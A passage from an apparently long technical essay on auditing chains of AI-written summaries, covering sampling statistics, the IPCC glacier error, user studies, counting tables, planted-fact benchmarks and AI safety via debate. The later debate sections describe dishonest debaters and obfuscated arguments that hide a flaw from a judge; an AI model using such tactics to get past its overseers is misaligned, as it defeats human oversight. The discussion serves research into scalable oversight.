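Auditing random paths is therefore a good way to find faults near the top, where one fault can affect many sources, but a poor way to find a misreading of a single report.

Checking randomly chosen paths can also put an upper limit on the overall failure rate. If 5% of paths were bad, the chance that n random paths would all be sound is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So if 59 random paths are all sound, the failure rate per path is below 5% with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 sound paths. To allow one failure and still claim a rate below 5%, an auditor needs 93 paths and must choose that number in advance.

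The figure of 59 applies to large collections. The hospital has only 64 paths, and checking 33 different ones is enough, because if four or more of the 64 were bad, the chance of picking 33 at random and missing every bad one would be less than 5%. But checking those 33 could mean judging 53 of the tree's 84 links, so the manager might as well check all 84. With 65,536 reports, checking 59 paths takes at most 472 judgements, compared with 87,380 for the whole tree.

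None of this shows that any particular conclusion is sound. A report with 1,000 single-path conclusions could pass the test and still contain dozens of bad ones, and conclusion A could be one of them.

An auditor who wants to assess conclusions should first pick a conclusion at random and then one of its paths. Conclusion B has 64 paths and conclusion A has one, so a sample drawn from the pooled paths of both traces would be almost entirely about B.

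### Random choice or choice by risk

Random choice suits someone deciding whether to rely on a system in general, or comparing two systems. The auditor should draw the sample after the report is final, so that nobody can polish the chosen paths beforehand.

Someone who has to act on a particular report should choose by risk instead. Good candidates are conclusions that would do serious harm if wrong, that are surprising or oddly precise, that rest on a single source, or that needed several repair attempts before the judge model accepted them. An opposing model can also choose the path. Risky paths will probably fail more often than average, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the whole report's. If there is time for both kinds of audit, it's best to keep their results separate.

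### The 2035 claim about Himalayan glaciers

A well-known human error shows what such an audit involves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes long reports and shorter summaries of them. Statements in the summaries end with bracketed section numbers that point to the chapters, and the chapters cite outside literature. A reader can follow a statement down through these references, much as the manager followed conclusion A.

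In section 10.6.2 of its volume on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC (2007) wrote that, if the present rate continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". In the next sentence, it projected that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The paragraph cited one publication for this, *An Overview of Glaciers, Glacier Retreat, and Subsequent Impacts* (2005), which the conservation group WWF had compiled from reports on three countries.

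In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied. It said the claim appeared in the chapter and that Box TS.6 of the same volume's Technical Summary repeated part of the paragraph. The IPCC's Synthesis Report, at the top of the chain, omits the date and has a more general passage about shrinking glaciers and water supply, which the IPCC defended as robust. The mistake therefore reached the Technical Summary but not the Synthesis Report, whose more general conclusion had other support. According to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, another volume of the same IPCC report contained a valid 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice.

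Two investigations followed the claim downwards. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to the journal *Science*, traced both sentences. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, then compared the documents line by line. Together they give this audit:

| Link | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical Summary to section 10.6.2 | Holds, because the box repeats part of the paragraph |
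| The date, from section 10.6.2 to the WWF report | Holds, because the WWF report also gives 2035 |
| The date, from the WWF report to a 1999 story in *New Scientist* | Holds, because the story gives 2035 and credits it to the glaciologist Syed Hasnain |
| The date, from *New Scientist* to Hasnain's unpublished 1999 report | Fails, because Hasnain's report gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance |
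| The areas, from section 10.6.2 to the WWF report | Fails, because the figure of 500,000 isn't there |

The second sentence fails at the first pointer, since anyone who looked for the areas in the WWF report would have caught the error. The 2035 date is harder to catch. The WWF report counts as a source document because the IPCC didn't write it, so an auditor who stopped there would have approved the date. But page 25 of the WWF report, as Skeptical Science quotes it, credits its claim about Himalayan glaciers to a 1999 report by a working group on glaciology. The question in step 7, whether the author is passing on somebody else's account, would have led an auditor to keep tracing.

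The areas probably go back to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350. Cogley and colleagues calculated that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 only if they lost ice 25 times as fast from 1999 onwards as they had between 1960 and 1999.

Banerjee and Collins argue that the WWF report wasn't the real source at all. Most of the paragraph matches an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* almost word for word, including the change from 2350 to 2035. The section's table of retreating glaciers also matches the magazine's, down to a slip in arithmetic. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, which is about 23 metres a year, but both tables divided by 21 years and got 135. The WWF report has the correct figure. (The IPCC has since corrected the table online.)

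The citation of WWF appeared only in the final draft, after a reviewer complained that the section had just one reference. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author found text with no source, looked for something on the same subject and cited that, though they call this speculation. If they are right, this is a human example of the weakness of adding citations after writing.

An auditor could have found serious problems from the page alone. The glaciers disappear in one sentence, but a fifth of their area survives in the next. In the IPCC's online version, the preceding paragraph gives the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about three million hectares (30,000 square kilometres), less than a third of the 100,000 square kilometres that were supposed to remain in 2035. The text also cites a table to support the claim that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others, but the table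 lists only Himalayan glaciers.

A reviewer noticed the problem with the table before publication. The writing team replied "Revised the section" but changed nothing. Banerjee and Collins found that the team had reported revisions in response to eight comments on the section, but the final text was unchanged in five of those cases. Someone auditing a chain should check the sentence itself, because a log entry may record a correction that was never made.

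A random sample would almost certainly have missed two sentences in a 938-page volume. Selecting claims to check by risk would have been much more likely to catch them, since a precise date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers is both surprising and important. The claim still remained in print for nearly three years.

### How much links help readers

The best evidence that links help people catch mistakes comes from Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*. They built an interface that shows a summary beside its source and highlights the matching passage when a reader points at a phrase. Twenty-one people took part and twenty finished, most of them from a hospital's council of patients and families. They answered questions about doctors' notes and had links for only half of the questions.

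Four of the questions concerned summaries in which GPT-4 had made real mistakes. To answer correctly, participants had to notice that the summary disagreed with the note, then select every correct option out of five. With links, they got 70% of these questions right in an average of 1.8 minutes, compared with 12.5% in 2.9 minutes without links. On four other questions, about summaries that doctors had checked, they got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could have been due to chance.

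The percentages correspond to 28 correct answers out of 40 with links and 5 out of 40 without. The statistical test ignores the fact that each person gave several answers, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Even with links, 12 answers were wrong. People were about equally confident in both conditions, although 35 of the 40 answers given without links were wrong, so an auditor's confidence is evidently not a useful check.

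Real audits are harder in some ways. The notes were only about 300 words long, there was one source and one level of summary, and the questions steered people towards the mistakes. Doctors reviewed 159 of the links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning and 12 were wrong.

The study also gives a less optimistic estimate of how long careful checking takes. Doctors needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate and correct one summary with its links. If those summaries averaged about 16 links each, as the 159 did, that is roughly 40 to 95 seconds per link. At that speed, checking Conclusion A's three links would take two to five minutes, and checking all 84 would take from about one hour to two and a quarter hours.

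Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for larger collections in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*. The tool splits each summary sentence into claims, marks each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and links it to passages in the sources. Eighteen people used it to do ten tasks on each of three collections of 60 news articles, with the documents arranged differently each time: in a plain list, on a map by relevance to the summary, and on a map with similar documents grouped together.

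| Arrangement | Tasks correct, out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List | 6.33 | 12.25 |
| Map by relevance to the summary | 8.61 | 8.24 |
| Map by similarity | 8.61 | 10.68 |

More than half of that gain came from identifying the topics in the collection and estimating how many documents discussed one of them, two tasks that have little to do with following a path. The layouts made hardly any difference to accuracy on the three tasks about support and contradiction. For one of these, finding the documents behind a sentence's verdict, the relevance map made people more confident but no more accurate. Every layout included the same links and verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether links help. A map of the collection seems useful for noticing what a summary leaves out, but a plain list is probably good enough for auditing conclusion A.

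The judge's background also matters. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, asked people whether source sentences supported summaries of reports on cyber threats. Experts in cyber security chose "full support" more often than analysts without that background. The experts may have correctly filled in what the text left unsaid, or been too generous. The hospital's manager could ask a nurse to judge the technical wording, as long as the nurse notes any step that relies on knowledge from outside the report.

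### Confirmation bias in reviewers

Someone who starts an audit from the conclusion already knows what the source is supposed to show. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a similar situation, in which people judged a model's answers to questions outside their own knowledge. The two-choice questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was actually right 75% of the time.

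In the larger of the two tasks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and then gave a final probability. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve accuracy.

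People became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. The effect persisted in the second group of recruits, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An auditor could make the same mistake with conclusion A by finding the ward, the pump and the word "off" in report 23 but overlooking that the pump was a spare.

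The experiment doesn't prove that confirmation bias was the cause. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any model's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 main participants, and two did worse than nearly all of them, so we can't conclude much from such a small group. The models are also old, and the participants had to search the whole web for evidence, which is harder than following a pointer to a single page.

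The other experiment suggests a possible remedy. Its 192 participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably (73% with the arguments and 69% without), but on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both sides did better. The team hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

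These results suggest some easy changes to the procedure, though none of the studies tried them on a chain of summaries. A colleague can give the auditor report 23 without conclusion A and ask what it shows about pump alarms, and the auditor can then compare that answer with conclusion A. If the auditor has already seen the conclusion, it may help to write down the best argument against each link before accepting it. The interface should hide the judge model's verdict until the auditor has decided.

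The auditor's miss rate is also worth measuring. Someone else can alter a few sentences so that they no longer match their sources, and mix these in with the real paths. Fifty-nine clean paths limit only the rate of faults that this auditor would notice. If she catches 70% of the planted errors, the limit on the true failure rate rises from 5% to about 7%. In the *Traceable Text* study, people without links answered 12.5% of questions correctly. If she caught only that share of the planted errors, the limit would be 40%.

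## Tracing conclusions that rest on many sources at once

Following one path can't settle conclusion B, and neither can opening all 30 reports that it cites. Several other common kinds of conclusion have the same problem:

| Claim | What the cited spans can show | How the claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Delayed handover was the most frequent cause" | 30 late handovers | The other 34 reports all share a different cause |
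| "Most reports agree that staffing was adequate" | 14 reports that call it adequate | The other 50 disagree or don't mention staffing |
| "No report mentions a flat battery" | Nothing, because there is no span to cite | One report describes a flat battery in other words |
| "Late handovers are rising" | 4 in the first quarter and 11 in the last | Staff filed more reports of every kind |

In each case, some of the evidence is in reports that the conclusion doesn't cite, so the trace has to cover the whole collection and record how each report counted toward the conclusion.

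### Sending a table up the tree

Counts written in prose are easily lost when summaries are merged. If one first-level summary mentions "three" late handovers and another mentions "several", the next summary can't give an exact total.

Keeping only the leading items at each merge can also produce a false result from accurate summaries. Suppose four second-level summaries each cover 16 incident reports and name only the most common cause. In every group, short staffing caused 5 incidents and another cause, different each time, caused 6. The final merge then includes four causes with 6 incidents each and omits short staffing, which caused 20 in total.

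The remedy is to send a table up the tree alongside the prose, with one row for each report:

| Report | Incident | Quarter | Main cause | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 35 | 3 | Delayed handover | "The night doctor came 40 minutes late" |
| 42 | 36 | 3 | Staffing | "I had eleven patients to myself" |
| 57 | 35 | 3 | Delayed handover | "I was ten minutes late taking over" |

A builder can produce it as follows:

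1. Fix the list of labels, define each one, and decide whether a report may have several causes.
2. Have a model read one report at a time and return a label with a quotation, which code then locates in the report.
3. At each merge, let code join the tables from below. The model can read the result but not rewrite it.
4. Let code confirm that each of the 64 identifiers appears exactly once, and then count.
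5. Have the model write the conclusion with a gap for the number. Code fills the gap and stores a pointer to the table and the counting rule.

The trace for B is then 64 rows and a rule, "count the rows whose main cause is delayed handover".

Recent tests support leaving the counting to code. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), a model that read the whole record answered one kind of question perfectly when it had about 16 events to count, but its accuracy fell to 80% with 31 events and 57% with 62. On another kind, its accuracy never exceeded 6%. A system that computed the count from stored evidence scored at least 97% on both. Truncated input caused most of the reading model's failures on software logs, but the model also miscounted when every step was visible, usually by counting too many.

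*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count up to 20 planted items in passages of up to 20,000 tokens. Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons, but accuracy still fell when the count was large and the passage was long. The paper attributes this to compounding errors. If a model mishandles each item with probability γ, it counts N items correctly with probability of about (1 − γ)ᴺ. With γ at 2%, a model would count 30 late handovers correctly about 55% of the time.

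A table doesn't remove this problem, because the model can also mislabel a report. If each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, all 64 will be right only 27% of the time. But some wrong labels cancel out in the total, and somebody can check each label in its row.

Models seem to handle single documents better. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), with 128,000 tokens of input, the best model scored 92.3% on facts from one document and 75.5% on questions that required counting or comparing across documents. The paper suggests splitting such questions into single-document lookups. In a larger-scale example from *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model wrote code that classified each of 3,182 entries with a separate model call and then worked out the answer.

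### Rereading 20 of the 64 reports

An auditor who doubts B can start by drawing 20 of the 64 reports at random and labeling them herself, without looking at the system's labels. If 30 of the 64 really name delayed handover, she should find it in about 9.4 of her 20 (20 × 30/64).

The exact chance of finding k is the number of ways to pick k of the 30 handover reports and 20 − k of the other 34, divided by the number of ways to pick any 20 of the 64:

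P(k) = C(30, k) × C(34, 20 − k) / C(64, 20)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up for k from 0 to 5 gives 1.7%.

If she finds 5 or fewer, she should stop relying on "30 of 64". A correct count would produce a sample this low only 1.7% of the time, which is not the same as B having a 1.7% chance of being right. The likelier explanations are that the system overcounted or used a different definition of "delayed handover" than she did. Finding 5 in 20 suggests a total of about 16, and if the total were 28 or more, a sample this low would occur less than 5% of the time. She shouldn't publish 16 as the new figure, though. With only 44 reports left to read, it makes sense to count them all.

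Finding 9 is consistent with a total of 30, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% interval for the total runs from 17 to 41. The test also often misses moderate inflation. She would find 5 or fewer 70% of the time if the true total were 15, but only 34% of the time if it were 20.

With the table, she learns far more from the same 20 reports, because she can compare her label for each report with the system's. If all 20 match, she can be 95% confident that no more than 7 of the 64 labels are wrong, because if 8 or more were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no mistakes at most 4% of the time. With at most 7 wrong labels, the total for handover is between 23 and 37.

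This can also settle whether "most frequent" is correct. Suppose the table has 30 reports for handover, 14 for equipment, 12 for staffing and 8 for everything else. If, in the worst case, 7 of the handover reports belong under equipment, handover would still lead by 23 to 21. If equipment had 16 reports instead, the worst case would be a tie, and she would have to read more.

### Two reports of one incident

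Reports 41 and 57 describe the same late handover, one from the nurse who waited and the other from the doctor who was late. Late handovers involve two shifts, so they may produce two reports more often than other incidents do. If 8 of them did, and nobody reported any other incident twice, the 30 handover reports describe 22 incidents and all 64 reports describe 56. The share due to handover then falls from 47% to 39%. "30 of 64 reports" is still accurate, but most readers will take it to mean incidents.

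Reports 41 and 57 lie under different second-level summaries, so no merge before the final report includes both. If each summary passes up a count, the final merge counts the incident twice, but if each passes up a list of incident identifiers, code can combine the lists and remove duplicates. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* uses this principle. Its extractor maps each record to one standard identity, and combining the outputs from up to 256 segments gave exactly the same result as a single pass.

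That system saves space with a sketch, a compact summary used to estimate the number of distinct items. Its average error on a million records was 1.6%. A traceable report should keep the full list of source identifiers instead, because readers can't open the sources behind an estimate, and even 65,536 identifiers take up little space.

Assigning the identities is the hard part. Code can propose matches by ward, date and time, but a person or a model has to decide whether two late handovers on the same evening were one incident. Combining two separate incidents makes the count too low.

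### One source that looks like two

Conclusion A would look stronger if two paths led to it. Suppose the system shows the model earlier summaries as context, as the book project did, and first-level summary 7 repeats the switched-off alarm from summary 6. When the model merges the two summaries, it writes "two reports describe a switched-off alarm", although both paths end at report 23.

Code can catch this by following every path to its source and counting distinct documents instead of paths. But it would still separately count a report whose author only heard about the alarm from the nurse who wrote report 23, even though the two documents reflect only one observation, like the WWF report and *New Scientist* on the 2035 date. Adding a column for whether the author saw the event would at least help an auditor find the reports to check.

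### Claims that something is absent

The conclusion "No report mentions a flat battery" has no passage to cite, so its trace has to be a record of the search: the identifiers and checksums of the documents, the question or search terms, the method, and a result for each document, including any the system couldn't read.

The search has to cover the source documents. If a summary doesn't mention batteries, that is poor evidence that the four reports it summarizes don't, because summaries leave out details.

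False absences are most likely when only one report contains the fact. If a search misses each mention independently 10% of the time, it will miss a single mention 10% of the time but all of three mentions only 0.1% of the time. Rereading reports at random doesn't help much, since a sample of 20 would leave out the one relevant report 69% of the time. A better check is to add differently worded mentions of flat batteries to copies of 20 reports and run the search on them. If it finds all 20, its miss rate for mentions of that kind is below 14% with 95% confidence.

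Current research agents may fail to detect that information is missing from their sources. *DRBench* (2025) gave agents a company's files and questions that required both those files and the web. In one task, the files contained no mention of FSMA 204, the food safety regulation in the question. Agents searched the web for broad phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of the regulation, and none found the relevant text. A builder should therefore make the system return "not found" for each document that lacks the information.

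### Disagreements and trends

The claim "Most reports agree that staffing was adequate" can be true or false depending on which reports are counted. Suppose 14 reports call staffing adequate, 10 call it inadequate and 40 don't mention it. The 14 are 58% of the reports that take a position, but only 22% of all 64. The table therefore needs a label for reports that don't mention staffing, and the conclusion should be "14 of the 24 reports that discuss staffing call it adequate, and 10 call it inadequate", with pointers to both groups.

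Every merge of summaries has to keep both the points that support a finding and the objections to it. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarising large collections, sorts points from the documents into themes and puts minority points that don't justify their own theme in an "Other" category. This is better than dropping them, but an objection to the main finding should stay next to that finding, where a reader will see it.

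When sources disagree about a single fact, a majority doesn't settle it. The nurse wrote that the doctor was 40 minutes late, and the doctor wrote ten. A merge should keep both figures with their pointers and let the reader decide whom to believe, rather than choose one or average them to 25 minutes. Builders should test whether merges preserve such conflicts, since even CAMS missed many known ones.

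For a trend, the table needs dates, and the conclusion needs a total to compare against:

| Quarter | Handover reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 47% |
| 4 | 11 | 23 | 48% |

Reports of late handovers nearly tripled, but so did reports overall, so the share barely changed. The hospital may have had more incidents, or staff may have become more willing to report them. We can't distinguish these explanations using the 64 reports, so the conclusion should give both columns.

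Models have had trouble with such questions when reading the sources directly. *Oolong* (2025) measures how well models can count and track changes over time across many entries, each easy to classify by itself. Most of the models tested scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens of input, though all of them are now at least a year old.

### A test with planted facts

Many sources can contain the same point, so a good test has to check both whether a system finds the point and whether it names all the sources that contain it. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Summary of a Haystack* by planting the facts in the sources.

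A language model generated subtopics for each collection, then specific facts, called insights, for each subtopic. It then wrote about 100 documents per collection, basing each on a random selection of insights, so that every insight appeared in at least five documents. The ten collections, half conversations and half news, average 93,000 tokens each. Each of the 92 tasks asks for a bullet-point summary of one subtopic, with citations. The prompt sets the number of bullet points to match the number of insights.

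The test has three scores:

- Coverage is 100 for each insight the summary fully covers, 50 for partial coverage and 0 otherwise, averaged over all the insights.
- Citation compares the cited documents with those that really contain the insight. It is the F1 score of precision and recall, averaged over the insights that the summary covers.
- Joint multiplies the two scores for each insight, then averages over all the insights.

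In the paper's example, a summary about exam stress should contain three insights. The summary fully covers the first, which appears in five documents, but cites only one of those and one wrong document. Citation precision is therefore 1/2 and recall is 1/5, which gives an F1 of 29%. The summary partly covers the second insight, with a citation F1 of 73%, and misses the third. Coverage is (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50, Citation is (29 + 73) / 2 = 51, and Joint is (29 + 36.5 + 0) / 3 = 22.

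The table below has some of the results. "Perfect search" means the researchers used their knowledge of where the insights were to select documents, up to a limit of 15,000 tokens.

| Input | Writer | Coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| Whole collection | Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Whole collection | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
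| Best ordinary search | Claude 3 Opus | 76.5 | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Best ordinary search | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.4 | 49.7 | 36.0 |
| Perfect search | Claude 3 Opus | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| Perfect search | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| Perfect search | People | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

With the whole collection, Claude 3 Opus covered about as many insights as people did with selected documents, but its citations were poor. Counting them would have given a reader a bad estimate of how many documents supported a point. This is the best argument in the data for building B's trace from a table rather than from the citations the model attaches to a sentence.

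The human figure is a rough reference point. Two people wrote ten summaries in two-hour sessions, all with perfect search, because reading the whole collection would have taken too long. The token limit left out some relevant documents, so the highest possible Citation score in that setting was about 84, and people came fairly close to it.

Because the insights are planted, code can score the citations exactly. Scoring coverage still requires a judge, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.72, compared with 0.77 between people. The documents are artificially tidy, since none refers to another. A hospital could run a similar test on its own chain of summaries by planting facts, including duplicates and contradictions, in invented reports.

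The order of the documents also mattered. GPT-4o's Joint score more than doubled, from 11.4 to 24.1, when the relevant documents came last. A builder can check for this effect by rerunning a merge with its inputs shuffled.

### Newer models on planted facts

No one seems to have published an absolute score for a 2026 model on the full test. The closest results come from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which reused the 92 tasks but with 20 documents instead of 100, and with each insight in three of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Joint score of 31.2, o3 30.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 29.3 and GPT-4.1 26.5. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 ones, because GPT-4o scored 23.9 on the smaller version, twice its score on the original. On the smaller version, about a year of progress raised scores by roughly seven points.

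The same paper also reports a test in which models received the documents two at a time and updated the summary after each pair, as in a running summary. GPT-4o fell to 10.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 24.9. After eight rounds, 20% of citations went to documents from the eighth round and only 8% to those from each of the second and third, although the earlier documents were still in the conversation. An even split would have given each round 12.5%. A count estimated from such citations would give the latest documents too much weight.

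Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Summarising was the most stable of their six kinds of task when information arrived gradually. But they report only the drop in score for summarising, not the score itself, so the result doesn't show how well newer models find and cite repeated facts.

*DRBench* is the closest to a successor. It has 1,093 insights across 100 tasks, most of them planted in company files among irrelevant material. OpenAI Deep Research with GPT-5, given the files directly, had the best results. It recovered 42% of the insights, and 84% of its claims were supported by the source they cited. The 42% may be a little low, because the judge read only a limited number of points from each report. Even so, a manager who audited that system's reports one path at a time would find most of the statements sound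 but could not tell that more than half of the planted insights were missing.

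## Letting an opposing model choose the path

A single misread report at the bottom of the hospital's tree lies on only one of 64 paths, so an auditor who picks a path at random will probably miss it. A second model that has read everything could tell her where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed something like this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

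In their game, two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows only one branch. If a strong opponent picks the branch that looks weakest and the answer survives, that is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players still gives some evidence about which moves were good.

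In the hospital, one model would defend conclusion A and the summaries beneath it. The opponent might reply that the alarm was "switched off" according to first-level summary 6, but in report 23 a nurse silenced it for two minutes. The manager checks that one link by reading both texts, then decides. She doesn't check the other 83 links, but the opponent could have pointed out a mistake in any of them.

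The 2018 proposal also covers answers too long for the judge to read. If the debaters were asked for a 100-page summary, they would show the judge small parts of it. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. A chain with frozen copies of its sources meets that requirement, because code can confirm that a quotation appears in report 23.

The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. An honest debater and a liar each claimed a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. They could try out moves on the judge before making them, which real debaters can't do with a person. From six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4%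 if the liar didn't have to stick to one false digit. This suggests freezing every summary in a chain before the opponent chooses a path, so that the defender can't rewrite a summary once somebody questions it.

### Settling a count along one path

If an opposing model chooses the path, checking one path can be enough even for conclusion B, "30 of 64 reports". Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the primes below some large number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the other debater picks that half. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

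The same game works on the incident reports:

1. The defender splits 30 into the counts for the four second-level summaries, say 8, 7, 9 and 6. The manager checks that they add up.
2. The opponent disputes the 9, which covers reports 33 to 48.
3. The defender splits the 9 into 2, 2, 2 and 3.
4. The opponent disputes the 3, which covers reports 45 to 48.
5. The defender names reports 45, 46 and 48.
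6. The opponent disputes report 46. The manager reads it and finds that the handover was on time.

The judge has read one report and done two small sums. She might have had to read dozens of reports at random to find the same error. Refuting a claim that something is absent is even simpler. If the claim is that no report mentions a flat battery, the opponent only has to quote one that does. Duplicates are harder to expose this way, because the two reports of one incident may be on different branches, in which case the opponent has to show the judge both.

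*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of debate called cross-examination, which is even closer to a chain of summaries. One debater writes out every step of a computation in advance, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step against its inputs. The paper proves that for a computation with m steps the judge needs to read at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, nearly all of which just identify the step to check. By the same reasoning, it takes 7 bits to identify one of the hospital's 84 links and 17 to identify one of the 87,380 links above 65,536 reports, and in both cases the judge then reads only that link.

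The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the result holds without that assumption and whether real language models show the same pattern.

### When an opponent's silence means something

When the opponent raises no objection, the manager learns something only if the opponent could have found a flaw and would have reported it. Beth Barnes, who ran human trials of debate at OpenAI, makes this point in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. A debate transcript is evidence for the winning side's answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms.

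A builder can measure how well an opponent finds flaws by planting errors in a copy of the tree and counting how many it reports. An opponent that finds 80% of misread reports catches as many, on average, as reading 80% of the paths at random, or about 51 of the 64. One that finds 10% catches as many as reading about six.

The opposing model's willingness to expose flaws is harder to establish. Training on the game rewards a model for winning, but an ordinary model told to "argue against this" has had no such training. It may agree too readily or invent objections. Barnes would probably use two copies of the same model so that the sides are evenly matched. In a chain of summaries, an opponent from another company seems the better choice, for the same reasons that apply to judge models.

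The judge also has to be able to decide the final step. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and that some disputes end in terms the judge doesn't know. They call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a hypothesis that experiments must test in each setting. Summaries are a favourable case because the last question about an incident report is usually easy to understand, such as "does this page say the alarm was off?"

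False alarms cause a more practical problem. Suppose one of the 84 links is bad and the opponent tests each link with a judge model that catches 80% of bad links and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The judge will flag about eight good links. If the opponent can't rank the flagged links and may show the manager only one, it has roughly a 10% chance of showing her the bad link. Restricting objections to the trace of the disputed conclusion helps a lot, since A's trace has only three links. The opponent should also have to say how the conclusion would change if the objection is right. Otherwise it could win by pointing out a trivial error, such as a misspelt ward name.

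### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more serious difficulty, a kind of dishonest argument that persisted through every rule change they tried. In their experiments, people who knew physics debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little about it. Changing the rules did fix several other problems. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited, so the rules let the opponent question a copy of that debater who didn't know how the debate had continued.

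In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither side knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. An honest argument can look the same to the judge if it is long and the opposing debater insists that it contains a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these sub-claims is false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number, which nobody can do. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, who can see that testing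 whether a number is composite is easier than factoring it. The dishonest arguments in their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

To build such an argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many plausible falsehoods that the wrong answer follows easily.

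Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if choosing branches at random would expose its flaws. Random choices can do this if the argument is small enough for them to find a single error, or if it is robust, meaning that it fails only if it contains many errors. They think many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

### How far the problem applies to summaries

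Barnes and Christiano don't discuss chains of summaries, so what follows is an inference from their argument. The problem looks mild for most sentences, because checking whether report 23 supports a sentence in summary 6 only requires reading two short texts, which is far easier than factoring a huge number. An opponent with a modest budget can test all 84 links, or even 87,380 if the conclusion is important enough. To get a flaw past the opponent, somebody would have to hide it where a model that reads both texts still can't see it.

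The same fact makes debate less impressive. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can check every step doesn't need an elaborate debate, since both sides can write out their whole argument and a model can go through it. If every link in a traced summary can be checked, an opposing model does much the same job as the judge models that already check citations. It adds most when a person has limited time, because it chooses which link the person should read.

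Three kinds of error are harder for an opponent to pin on one link:

- Drift. No single link is clearly wrong, so the rules should let the opponent skip the summaries and put the conclusion directly beside report 23.
- Omission. The sentence saying that the pump was a spare never entered summary 6, so it has no link to dispute. The opponent needs access to the source documents and the right to quote any part of them.
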